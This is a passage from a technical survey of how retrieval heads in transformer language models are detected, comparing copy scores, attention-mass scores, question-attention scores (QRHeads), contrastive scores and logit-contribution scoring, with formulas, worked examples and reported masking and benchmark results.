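$$S_h^{\text{CompressKV}}=\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}[y_t\in A]\sum_{j\in A}\alpha_{t,j}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token the model generates at step $t$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y_t\in A]$ is 1 when that token belongs to the answer and 0 otherwise, so the score ignores steps where the model generates any other token.

Neither formula is as broad as the argument for it. In the John-and-Mary test, $A$ covers only the correct favorite thing, so a head gets no credit for attending to the ages. Reasoning affects the HeadKV score only indirectly, because the needle also contains a wrong answer and the model has to pick the right one. Lin and colleagues' indicator gives no credit at a step where the model replaces a word of the answer with a synonym. Both scores relax the copying rule, but they still detect heads using answers that the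 model repeats.

### Leaving out the sink

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* widens the target to all the facts that support the answer. Its authors tested the definition on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. At each step, they divide the head's attention to the supporting facts, $F$, by its attention to the whole context except the attention sinks and a local window of recent tokens:

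$$S_{h,t}=\frac{\sum_{j\in F}\alpha_{t,j}}{\sum_{j\notin\,\text{sinks}\,\cup\,\text{local}}\alpha_{t,j}}$$

They exclude both because neither kind of attention has much to do with long-range retrieval. A head counts as a retrieval head at a given step if its score exceeds a threshold.

The exclusions can completely change a ranking. For example, we could compare two heads as the model writes "sandwich", where the relevant text is the three tokens "eat a sandwich". We assume each head thinly spreads the attention it gives to the local window and the rest of the context over many tokens.

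| | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token (the sink) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Attention to "eat", "a", "sandwich" | 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.12 |
| Attention to the local window | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Attention to the rest of the context | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Copying rule, this step | 0 | 1 |
| HeadKV score, this step | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| CompressKV score, this step | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Ratio, leaving out the window only | 0.06 | 0.33 |
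| Ratio, leaving out the window and the sink | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Head C scores 0.06/0.98, or about 0.06, when the denominator includes the sink. Excluding the sink reduces the denominator to 0.08 and raises the score to 0.75, twice that of head D.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the score is for. Head C is selective, since three quarters of its attention outside the sink and recent tokens goes to the relevant text. But head D gives that text five times as much attention, so it probably contributes more to the answer. Noise can also produce a high score. A head with 99.8% of its attention on the sink and the window would score 0.75 by giving the facts 0.15%. A minimum for the denominator would prevent this, but the formula has none, and the paper doesn't specify the window size or the threshold value.

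Masking results suggest that the ratio finds heads that matter. Llama-3.1-8B did far worse on HotpotQA when the researchers masked the heads that scored highest at each step than when they masked the same number of random heads or heads with the highest average scores.

### Other choices that change the ranking

Replacing the maximum with a sum makes the score more lenient but less precise. For a ten-token answer, one head might give 0.5 of its attention at each step to the exact token the model is about to write, while another gives 0.05 to each of the ten tokens. Both have an attention mass of 0.5, although only the first follows the answer token by token. Scoring them equally is right if a retrieval head is any head that reads the relevant text, but wrong if the head is supposed to select the next token. HeadKV's top-$n$ condition is a compromise, because it ignores very thinly spread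 attention but doesn't count only the most-attended token.

Lin and colleagues add up scores across steps without dividing by the number of steps, so a ten-token answer can contribute up to ten points and a one-token answer at most one. This doesn't change the ranking of heads within a single trial, but long answers dominate the total over many trials. HeadKV avoids this by averaging over steps.

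The length of the relevant text is the other concern, because a longer span catches more attention by chance. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives 0.01 to a ten-token span and 0.10 to a hundred-token one. Gema and colleagues correct for this in a score that they built as an experimental control. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $T$ tokens, it is

$$M^{+}-\frac{n}{T-n}\,M^{-}$$

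where $M^{+}$ is the attention mass on the needle and $M^{-}$ is the mass everywhere else. Evenly spread attention now scores exactly zero. In a long text, though, the correction is tiny. With a three-token needle in 5,000 tokens, head C would still score about 0.06 and head D about 0.30. Correcting for length therefore leaves a head with a heavy sink near the bottom of the ranking, while excluding the sink can put it at the top.

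The last choice is which positions to measure attention from. All of these scores use the positions where the model generates its answer. By then, the model may already have combined the relevant facts in earlier layers and at earlier positions. In the John-and-Mary example, it could compare the ages while it processes the question and then need only the favorite thing when it answers. A detector that measures attention only from the answer positions would miss the heads that made the comparison possible, which is one reason to measure from the question's tokens instead.

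### Results from caches and masking

HeadKV gives every head a small basic cache and distributes the rest of the cache budget in proportion to the heads' scores. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and an average budget of 128 entries per head, and half of each head's budget goes into a common pool of 65,536 entries. A head with 1% of the total score receives 655 entries from the pool and has 719 in total, while a head with a score of zero has only its basic 64.

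Fu and colleagues changed the scoring rule and the needles separately, which makes it possible to see what each contributed. These are average scores on six question-answering datasets from LongBench, with 128 entries per head:

| How the method divides the cache | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among heads (SnapKV, an earlier method) | 26.43 | 26.65 |
| By copy score, plain needles | 30.38 | 31.01 |
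| By attention score, plain needles | 31.04 | 31.02 |
| By attention score, reasoning needles | 32.00 | 31.41 |
| No compression | 32.90 | 32.98 |

Most of the gain came from giving heads unequal amounts of memory, and the copy score was already good enough for deciding how much each head should get. Switching from the copy score to attention mass added 0.66 points for Llama and 0.01 for Mistral. The reasoning needles added another 0.96 and 0.39. Fu and colleagues didn't test the copy score with reasoning needles, so the needles might have improved its results just as much.

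The gains also vary between datasets. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, the full method outperformed the copy score by 3.80 points with Llama but trailed it by 1.65 with Mistral. In a separate test that hides the facts for short reasoning problems in long texts, the full method raised Llama's average from 55.16% to 56.84%, close to the uncompressed model's 57.04%, but raised Mistral's only from 42.94% to 43.09%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the copy score does well in this test because the answers still appear in the hidden facts and because the two scores select some of the same heads.

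In CompressKV, Lin and colleagues use the four highest-scoring heads in each layer to select the tokens that the whole layer keeps in its cache. Other cache methods often keep the tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. Heads that attend only to the start and end of the text can dominate this selection within a key-value group, and the cache then loses tokens from the middle. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and 256 entries per layer, CompressKV's selection method averaged 44.96 on LongBench, compared with 43.76 for SnapKV. Dividing the cache unequally between layers raised the average further to 45.43.

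The number of heads made little difference: two heads per layer gave 44.33, twelve gave 44.96 and 24 gave 44.30. Even using 24 of a layer's 32 heads did better than SnapKV, so part of the benefit may come from excluding the least suitable heads, or from making one choice for the whole layer, and less from finding a few special heads. The fixed quota also gives every layer four "semantic retrieval heads", whatever their scores. In Mistral's first two layers, no head scores above zero under the copying rule, and scores under the new rule are low but positive.

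Masking gives stronger support. Disabling the 30 heads with the highest copy scores in the same Mistral model reduced accuracy on the needle test by about 12%, whereas disabling the top 30 by attention mass reduced it by about 74%. This is surprising because the needle test rewards plain copying, which the copy score was designed to detect. Lin and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, they report these comparisons only for needle tests, so masking the heads with the highest attention mass may also have damaged the model more generally. Some of the heads identified only by attention mass are in early layers, such as head 18 in layer 7 of Mistral, and many later computations may depend on them.

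As a control on non-literal retrieval, Gema and colleagues ablated different sets of 50 heads in Qwen3-8B and tested it on NoLiMa, using ROUGE-L to measure overlap with the correct answer. The intact model scored 0.401. Its score fell to 0.337 without the heads that had the highest copy scores on NoLiMa itself, to 0.292 without the copying heads from a plain needle test, and to 0.148 without the heads selected by the length-corrected attention score. Attention mass is clearly a better guide than copying here, although across six models it was less reliable than a score that also accounts for what each head writes.

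### Whether attention shows influence

The main objection to all these scores is that a model can attend to a word that has little effect on its output. Researchers debated this before anyone looked for retrieval heads. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would have led to a different prediction.

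For the first question, they compared the weights with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input, and with the effect of deleting a word. Attention was often uncorrelated with the gradient measures. For the second question, they shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights, and concluded that standard attention doesn't provide a meaningful explanation of a prediction. If two very different patterns of attention lead to the same output, it is hard to see why either should count as the reason for it.

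In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also object that Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, so it could find patterns that the trained model might never produce. The search was also run separately for each input, which is much easier than finding one alternative model that attends differently on every input and still makes the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four other tests that take the whole model into account.

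Their criticism weakens the claim that attention is never an explanation, but it doesn't establish that attention mass measures influence. The exchange was also mainly about recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time, and about explanations of single predictions. Gema and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt in transformers. They prove that scores like HeadKV's and CompressKV's can't distinguish two heads that attend identically but produce different outputs.

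A fair reply is that a detector only has to find useful heads. Fu and colleagues average attention over many trials, use the result to divide up memory, and check whether the model still performs well. They don't need to explain any particular answer, so if performance holds up, the score is good enough for this purpose, even if some high-scoring heads contribute little.

The reply is especially strong for cache compression, which mostly requires knowing which tokens a head can discard. If a head's weight on a position is close to zero, the head takes almost nothing from that position unless the value vector there is unusually large. A high weight is much weaker evidence that the head uses the information at a position, as attention sinks show. The claim that a head retrieves the answer relies on this weaker evidence.

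A head's usefulness also depends on the task. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find heads whose caches a model needs to reason well, and reports that they differ from retrieval heads. This casts some doubt on HeadKV's attempt to capture retrieval and reasoning in a single score. *SGD-KV* (2026) argues that retrieval tests, including HeadKV's, miss heads that combine information from across a text, and uses a summarization task to look for them. Most of the input may be relevant to a summary, so attention mass on a short, marked span can't identify the heads that combine it.

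## The view that a retrieval head links the question to the evidence

When a question comes after the text, its tokens can attend back to the relevant passage before the model starts to answer. Under a third definition, a retrieval head is one that gives much of its attention to the passage that answers the question while the model processes the question. The detector doesn't use the model's answer, so the model doesn't need to generate one.

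### Ranking documents by attention

The definition grew out of work on search. Search systems often use a fast method, such as keyword matching, to collect candidate documents, and then a slower re-ranker to sort them by relevance. A language model can re-rank documents by writing out a ranked list, but weaker models often get the format wrong. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, found that Mistral 7B produced a usable list only 34.3% of the time with RankGPT, which uses this approach. They proposed deriving the ranking from the model's attention instead.

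Their method, in-context re-ranking, puts the candidate documents in the prompt and the search query after them. It then scores each document in three steps:

1. For every token in the document, add up the attention weights it receives from the query's tokens, across all heads and layers, and divide by the number of query tokens.
2. Do the same with "N/A" in place of the query, and subtract the result.
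3. Drop any token whose score is more than two standard deviations below the document's average, and add up the rest.

The second step, calibration, removes attention that a token would receive regardless of the query. In Llama-3.1-8B, punctuation, titles, names, and documents near the start and end of the prompt received a lot of attention even when the query was "N/A". Calibration adds only about 30% to the computation because the model can reuse the documents' cached keys and values.

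Chen and colleagues tested what each part of the method contributes, using nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 100 of how close the relevant documents are to the top of the list. On two search datasets, the full method averaged 57.1 with Llama-3.1-8B. The average fell to 50.0 without calibration and to 46.3 with attention from only the last query token. The last token can attend to the whole query, so this larger drop suggests that attention from different query tokens locates different parts of the evidence.

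The attention patterns also reflect more than shared words. For the false claim that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*, keyword search ranked a passage about one of Kieślowski's films first. In-context re-ranking chose the passage that refutes the claim, and the name of the real director, George A. Romero, received some of the strongest attention. But shared words still cause errors. On a dataset where many irrelevant documents repeat the query's words, in-context re-ranking with Llama scored 35.3, while RankGPT scored 41.4.

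### From documents to heads

In-context re-ranking uses all heads to find out which documents are relevant. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, reversed the procedure. They took questions whose relevant passages they already knew and used them to find out which heads attend to those passages. They call the best ones QRHeads, short for query-focused retrieval heads. The question-attention score of a head $h$ on one example is

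$$Q_h=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\;\sum_{j\in G}\alpha_{t,j}$$

where $q$ is the set of question tokens and $G$ is the set of positions in the relevant passages. In words, it is the attention mass that an average question token gives to the evidence. The detector averages this score over all its examples and ranks the heads.

Suppose the question is "Who founded Acme", with one token per word. The relevant passage is "Rosa Diaz started Acme in 1998", and another passage says "Acme sells ladders". Two heads might distribute their attention like this:

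| Question token | Head E, relevant passage | Head E, other passage | Head F, relevant passage | Head F, other passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| founded | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Acme | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Head E has a question-attention score of 0.40 and head F has a score of 0.45. The columns for the other passage don't affect either score, so head F ranks higher even though it can't distinguish between the two passages. The score also gives equal weight to every word of the relevant passage, so a head can get full credit by matching "Acme" with "Acme" without ever attending to "Rosa Diaz".

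Zhang and colleagues detected heads using two separate sets of examples: 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about details in long chat histories, and 128 from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. They needed labels for the relevant passages but not the correct answers. They kept the top 16 heads for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (1.6% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B) and the top 32 for Llama-3.1-70B. Because the number of heads is fixed, every model has QRHeads, however low its heads score.

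The selection of heads is fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues drew three separate sets of 128 questions from Natural Questions, any two sets yielded at least 50 of the same top 64 heads, and the choice of set changed re-ranking scores by no more than 0.3 points. Heads found in texts of 32,000 tokens also worked at 128,000. Their recall on LongMemEval was 85.2%, against 85.6% for heads found at the full length, but on two search datasets they scored 63.9 against 67.2.

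The order of the prompt matters more than any of these choices. Because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, every head would score zero if the question came before the documents. The score therefore describes what heads do when the question comes after the documents, which is the usual layout for search and long-document questions.

### What the selected heads can do

Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model failed the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 heads with the highest copy scores did much less damage, even though they had found the copying heads with needle tests and the QRHeads with chat histories. The two sets shared only 8 heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 16 QRHeads also did more damage than masking 16 copying heads, but the difference shrank when they masked 32. Masking shows that the model relies on these heads, but it can't establish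 what they do.

The other evidence comes from using the heads to find passages. Zhang and colleagues scored each passage by the average attention it received from the question in the selected heads, minus the score for "N/A". They compared different ways of selecting heads, with 16 heads in every selected set. The table gives nDCG@10 on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from many fields, and the percentage of relevant chat passages retrieved on LongMemEval.

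| Heads used | Detection data | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All | None | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| Copy score | Needle tests | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| Question attention | Needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| Question attention | Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
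| Question attention | LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

QRHeads beat all the alternatives on both tasks. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 78.2% for the all-heads method with Llama on LongMemEval, which narrows the gap but doesn't change the ranking. They shuffled the documents for the BEIR figures. When the documents kept the order of the original keyword search, QRHeads had a smaller advantage over all heads with Llama, 49.7 to 48.5.

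The copying heads also do better than all heads together, especially on LongMemEval. So heads that attend to the right word when the model writes an answer tend to attend to the right passage when it reads the question.

### Whether the rule or the data matters more

Zhang and colleagues changed both the scoring rule and the detection data, and the table shows the effect of each change. With Llama on BEIR, switching from the copy score to question attention on the same needle tests raised the result from 43.4 to 46.8. Switching from needle tests to Natural Questions then raised it to 47.5. The scoring rule therefore accounts for 3.4 of the 4.1 points gained with Llama. With Qwen, it accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 points gained.

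On LongMemEval, the new scoring rule also generally added more than the detection data. For Qwen, the rule added 9.0 points, and detecting heads on LongMemEval added another 3.5. The exception was Llama, for which the rule added 1.9 points and the LongMemEval examples added 2.2. These examples came from the same benchmark as the test, although Zhang and colleagues kept the questions separate. When they used Natural Questions instead, the data added only 0.5 points in either model. Overall, the scoring rule matters more than the data, and realistic data helps most when it resembles the final task.

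It is less clear which part of the rule produces the gain. Unlike the copy score, question attention measures attention from the question's tokens instead of the answer's, and it sums attention over a whole passage instead of checking for a single matching token. The comparison doesn't include a detector that sums attention from the answer's tokens, like the one in HeadKV, so the gain might come mostly from summing attention rather than from measuring it from the question.

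The test also favors QRHeads because it ranks passages by question attention, the quantity the detector used to choose those heads. Zhang and colleagues chose the copying heads for their behavior during generation but judged them by their behavior while the model reads the question. A win for QRHeads is therefore unsurprising. The masking results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the new rule finds heads the model depends on.

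### Attention to the wrong passages

Head F in the example above scores well while giving just as much attention to an irrelevant passage. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, see this as the main flaw in the question-attention score. They prove that a head can attend more to the relevant document than another head does and still be worse at separating it from the alternatives. Their own score compares the relevant document with its competitors:

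$$C_h=\frac{\exp(s_h^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s_h^{+}/\tau)+\sum_i \exp(s_{h,i}^{-}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_h^{+}$ is the head's question attention to the relevant document, $s_{h,i}^{-}$ is its question attention to irrelevant document $i$, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how much small differences count. With $\tau=0.1$, head E scores 0.97 and head F scores 0.50, which reverses their order.

Tran and colleagues applied both scores to the same 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 that looked similar, and kept the top 8 heads for each score. On BEIR, the contrastive heads beat QRHeads on average in all four models tested, by 0.8 to 3.8 points. The difference was largest on Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions and many candidates are near matches. QRHeads did worse there than all heads together in all four models. With Qwen3-4B, for example,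 QRHeads scored 61.0, all heads together scored 71.3, and contrastive heads scored 81.2.

The results also depend on the formula used to compare documents. When Tran and colleagues subtracted the attention on irrelevant documents, the average for Mistral 7B was 48.6, slightly below the 48.9 for QRHeads. When they divided by it, the average for Qwen3-4B fell to 18.0, because a head that puts almost no attention on the irrelevant documents gets a huge score however little it puts on the relevant one. They also tuned the temperature for each model, to 0.1 for Llama and Qwen but 0.001 for Mistral and Granite. At 0.001, a difference of 0.005 in attention multiplies the odds by nearly 150, so the score comes close to counting how often the relevant document gets the most attention.

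Document length also biases the ranking, as it does other measures of attention mass. Tran and colleagues found more than 4,000 cases in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With Mistral and no calibration, the relevant document outscored the longest irrelevant one in 27% of these cases with all heads and 50% with QRHeads. Calibration, which subtracts the "N/A" score, raised these figures to 57% and 68%. Selecting heads therefore removes some of the bias towards long documents, and calibration removes more.

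### Changing the heads or the question

Some researchers kept the basic score and built trained re-rankers on it. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) starts from the top 16 QRHeads of Qwen3-4B, selected with 1,000 questions about stories. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) selects heads separately for each question instead of using the same ones throughout, because the useful heads can differ from one question to the next. If so, a head with a high average score may be excellent for some questions and useless for others.

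Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *Re³Rank*, object to using the question's tokens to find the evidence. A question such as "Who was the spouse of the newspaper's founder?" doesn't contain the founder's name, so its tokens have little to match against the passage about the spouse. In their method, one model reads the question and the candidate passages and writes out reasoning, which can supply the missing name. They then measure attention from the reasoning's tokens to each candidate, using only two heads of a second model. They chose these heads because they attend strongly from the reasoning to relevant passages in 800 labeled examples.

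Across nine benchmarks, the version with 4 billion parameters averaged 82.23 on nDCG@10, 3.11 points more than the trained re-ranker built on QRHeads. Yan and colleagues trained both models for ranking, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gain. The change also brings the definition closer to the ones that measure attention during the answer. The first model may already have found and named the evidence by the time the second model reads the reasoning, which would make the two heads' task much easier than linking a bare question to a passage.

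### Finding the evidence and using it

All these results concern how well heads rank passages, but a head can rank passages well without the model using it to answer. Zhang and colleagues found a wide gap between finding and using evidence on CLIPPER, a benchmark in which models judge whether claims about a book are true. The three chapters ranked highest by QRHeads from Llama-3.2-3B included 87.9% of the relevant ones, compared with 95.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model. When each model then judged the claims using its selected chapters, the small one scored 24.0% and the large one 76.7%.

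Tran and colleagues' pruning experiments support the same conclusion. The contrastive heads are mostly in the middle layers, and removing the last half of the layers in Mistral and Llama left re-ranking accuracy nearly unchanged. A model without those layers would probably not write a good answer, so the information needed for ranking must be present well before the model has computed its answer. With QRHeads, results held up only until 30% to 40% of the layers were removed.

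Gema and colleagues object that attention scores don't account for what a head writes. The objection also applies to question attention, although they didn't test QRHeads. It needs some adjustment here because a head that works while the model reads the question writes into the question's positions, and later heads may carry the information to the answer. The earlier head's direct effect on the answer could then be small even if the answer depends on that head.

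Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand the mechanism that makes QRHeads effective. They tested only English and say it is unclear whether the method extends to tasks such as summarization. That extension is difficult because the method needs labeled passages, and a summary may have no short relevant passage to label.

### Steering attention during generation

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly studied the gap between finding evidence and using it. Their test gives a model a long list of links between nodes in a network and asks it to trace a path from one node to another. At each step, exactly one link is correct. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's single-step accuracy fell from more than 90% to about 20%.

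At most steps, the right link still ranked in the top 5% of links by attention from the QRHeads. But the amount of attention they gave it fell sharply as the list of links grew, roughly in line with accuracy. The model seemed to rank the links correctly internally but give the top one too little attention to act on it.

DySCO tries to correct this by making all heads pay more attention to whatever the QRHeads attend to. It requires no training and repeats the following procedure for each new token:

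1. Run the model only as far as the middle layers, where the QRHeads are, and average their attention to every earlier token. Blend the result with the averages from previous steps to smooth it.
2. Select the most attended tokens until they account for 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
3. Run the full model, adding $\log\beta$ to the scaled query-key product of each selected token in every head.

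Adding $\log\beta$ to a token's attention score before the softmax multiplies the token's exponential by $\beta$. Ye and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 or 2.5. If a head gives the selected tokens 0.30 of its attention, a $\beta$ of 2 raises their share to 0.60/1.30, or 0.46, and the other tokens' shares shrink proportionally.

At 16,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the path task from 19% to 33%. At 32,000 tokens, it raised that model's accuracy only from 1% to 2%, but raised Qwen3-32B's from 21% to 33%. On LongBench v2, a benchmark of difficult questions about long documents, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 43.4% to 51.2% on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Its main drawback is slower generation, which dropped from 6.1 tokens per second to 3.6 with an input of 100,000 tokens.

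Ye and colleagues also ran DySCO with 16 random heads in place of the QRHeads. On the path task, random heads gave almost no benefit, reaching 20% accuracy. On LongBench v2 they scored 47.0%, achieving nearly half of the full gain. Part of that improvement seems to come from concentrating attention on fewer tokens, and the rest from the choice of heads. Selecting the tokens once at the start and keeping them throughout gave 23% on the path task and 47.5% on LongBench v2, so updating the selection as the model writes helps.

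DySCO also extends the proposed role of QRHeads. Zhang and colleagues selected these heads for their attention from the question, and Ye and colleagues used the same heads' attention from each newly generated token. The results suggest that the heads attend to relevant text both when the model processes the question and when it generates text, and that tokens outside the question can also direct their attention.

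### Questions about images

The copy score has no obvious equivalent when the evidence is a picture, because the prompt contains no words for the model to repeat. Question attention is easy to adapt because vision-language models convert images into visual tokens, and a detector can add up the attention from the question to those tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for six models from the Qwen and Gemma families in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*. They hid sentences and pictures in long web pages that mixed text with images, and they subtracted the score for an "N/A" question both when selecting heads and when ranking documents.

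Between 4.4% and 10.2% of heads accounted for half of the total positive score, depending on the model and task. Li and colleagues found that the top 5% of heads for text and the top 5% for images shared 51% of their members on average. When they turned the hidden sentence into an image of the same words, the overlap with the text heads was 79%. The content of the evidence therefore seems to matter more than whether the model receives it as text or as an image.

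Qwen3-VL-8B answered 55.0% of the image questions correctly with all its heads. Accuracy fell to zero when Li and colleagues masked the 58 heads they had detected, and to 35.7% when they masked 58 random ones. Masking random heads from the same layers as the detected ones lowered it further, to 22.8%, so some of the damage comes from disturbing those layers at all. In a narrower test, they left the detected heads running and blocked only their attention from the question and the answer to the evidence. Accuracy again fell to zero on image questions, and it fell from 100% to 20.6% on text questions.

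Masking the heads only while the model wrote its answer did much less harm than also masking them while it read the prompt. This supports the idea that an important part of retrieval happens before the answer begins, and the copy score can't detect that part.

Li and colleagues then used the heads from Qwen3-VL-8B to find pages in long documents containing charts, tables and figures. Averaged across document types, the top-ranked page contained the evidence 64.7% of the time, compared with 61.8% when they used all heads and 57.0% for the best dedicated search model they tested. Using the vision-language model's attention therefore accounted for 4.8 points of the 7.7-point advantage over the search model, and selecting heads added the other 2.9. The selected heads also varied with input length. For image questions, only 60% of the heads selected at 128,000 tokens were also selected at 8,000,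 yet masking the heads selected at either length severely reduced performance at the other.

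## The view that a retrieval head writes the answer

Attention weights show where a head reads, but later layers can use only what the head writes into the residual stream. Under a fourth definition, a retrieval head is one whose output from the relevant text makes the correct answer more likely. In the earlier "in Paris" example, heads A and B attend identically, but head B's output from "Paris" adds 4 to the logit for "France" and head A's adds nothing, so only head B qualifies if "France" is the correct answer.

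Researchers sorted heads by the answers they promote before the term "retrieval head" existed. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes "memory heads", which promote an answer the model memorized in training, from "in-context heads", which promote a competing answer in the prompt. Scaling the output of one memory head changed the model's answer more often than scaling that of one in-context head. In July 2026, Gema and colleagues applied this kind of measurement to long texts with Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS).

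### From attention to the answer's logit

LOCOS runs the model on needle trials from NoLiMa and keeps those in which the output contains more than half the words of the correct answer. At each step where the model generates a correct answer token $y_t$, the detector calculates how much the head adds to that token's logit from each position *j*:

$$\phi_{t,j}=u_{y_t}\cdot o_{t,j}=\alpha_{t,j}\left(u_{y_t}\cdot W_O v_j\right)$$

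Here $u_{y_t}$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, and $o_{t,j}$ is the head's output from position *j*, as before. The result is large only if the head both attends to the position and writes in the direction of the answer. Attention sinks need no special rule, because a sink's short value vector keeps its contribution small.

A head could also raise the answer's logit from everywhere in the text, for instance because it favors common names. LOCOS cancels this by comparing the needle with an equally long stretch of average text. For a needle $K$ of $n$ tokens in a context of $T$ tokens, the contrast is

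$$\Phi_t=\sum_{j\in K}\phi_{t,j}-\frac{n}{T-n}\sum_{j\notin K}\phi_{t,j}$$

Gema and colleagues give a worked example with numbers chosen to show the typical scale, not taken from a real trial. The answer is "Yuki", and the needle has 12 tokens in a context of 3,000. The head gives a weight of 0.08 to "Kiasma", the name of a museum in Helsinki, which adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". The whole needle adds 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the contrast is 4.7 minus 0.23, or about 4.5. Without this adjustment for length, the rest of the text would outweigh the needle by 12 to 1, even though the average needle token contributes about 20 times as much as the average token elsewhere.

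The head's final score is the average of $\Phi_t$ over all answer steps in the trials kept. Every step counts equally, so a four-token answer has twice the influence of a two-token answer. The score can be negative when the head's push towards the answer comes mainly from outside the needle, or when the head reads the needle and pushes against the answer.

Because the detector sums over the whole needle, its score doesn't show which needle token the head's contribution came from. Since a NoLiMa needle can contain the answer, some high-scoring heads may just copy it, and others may pass on a name that an earlier head had moved to "Kiasma". The paper's title calls these heads "non-literal", a term that fits the test better than the behavior of each head.

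### Why the copy score is a special case

Gema and colleagues prove that their score and the copy score agree under three assumptions:

1. The head copies, so what it writes from a position is roughly the unembedding row of the token at that position.
2. The rows of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, so writing one token adds almost nothing to the logit of another.
3. The head puts nearly all its attention on a single position.

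The first assumption lets us replace $W_O v_j$ with $u_{x_j}$, where $x_j$ is the token at position *j*. By the second, the product $u_{y_t}\cdot u_{x_j}$ is then $\lVert u_{y_t}\rVert^2$ if the two tokens are the same and about zero if they differ. By the third, only the most attended position, $j^*$, matters. In a plain needle test the answer's words rarely occur outside the needle, so the second half of the contrast drops out, leaving

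$$\Phi_t\approx\alpha_{t,j^*}\,\lVert u_{y_t}\rVert^2\;\mathbb{1}[j^*\in K]\;\mathbb{1}[x_{j^*}=y_t]$$

The two indicators are the copy score's two conditions, so the copy score is the same measure without the size of the push. That is why it works well in the test Wu and colleagues designed it for.

Real models meet these assumptions only roughly. For example, the rows for "Eat" and "eat" probably point in similar directions, so a near match would raise a head's LOCOS score somewhat but not its copy score.

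A second proof, about attention mass, shows that if a head writes the same amount towards the answer from every position, LOCOS reduces to the length-corrected attention score described earlier, multiplied by a constant. Gema and colleagues say that copying heads meet this condition, but that conflicts with their first proof, in which a copying head writes towards "sandwich" only from positions that hold "sandwich". The second proof is more useful for showing that attention mass does not measure differences in what a head writes from different positions.

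The first assumption fails for a head that attends to "Kiasma" and writes "Yuki". In Gema and colleagues' tests, the top head's average copy score fell from 0.97 on the plain needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to the scoring rule, not to a change in how the model retrieves.

Answer length may also explain some of the drop, since NoLiMa answers have only two to five tokens. If Gema and colleagues still divided by the needle's length, a head that perfectly copied a two-token name from a 12-token needle would score 0.17. The score fell to 0.03, well below that, but the thirtyfold ratio overstates how much the non-literal question alone contributes.

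### Removing the heads that write

Gema and colleagues tested the definition on six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They detected heads in texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and measured the effect of ablation on 800 other NoLiMa trials. To ablate a head, they replaced its query vector with an average from 50 trials. The head then spreads its attention almost evenly, whatever the text contains, so it can no longer pick out the needle.

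In Qwen3-8B, ablating five LOCOS heads lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.321, while ablating the five heads with the highest copy scores on plain needles left it at 0.406. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score to 0.000, compared with the 0.292 already given for the copying heads. Ablating random heads never lowered it below 0.358. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads also reduced the score to nearly zero in four of the other models, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

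The comparison with copying heads changes several things at once, because LOCOS also sums over the needle, subtracts a baseline and uses NoLiMa for detection. The attention-only control, which is the length-corrected attention score described earlier, isolates the effect of including what a head writes. These are the ROUGE-L scores they report for three of the models:

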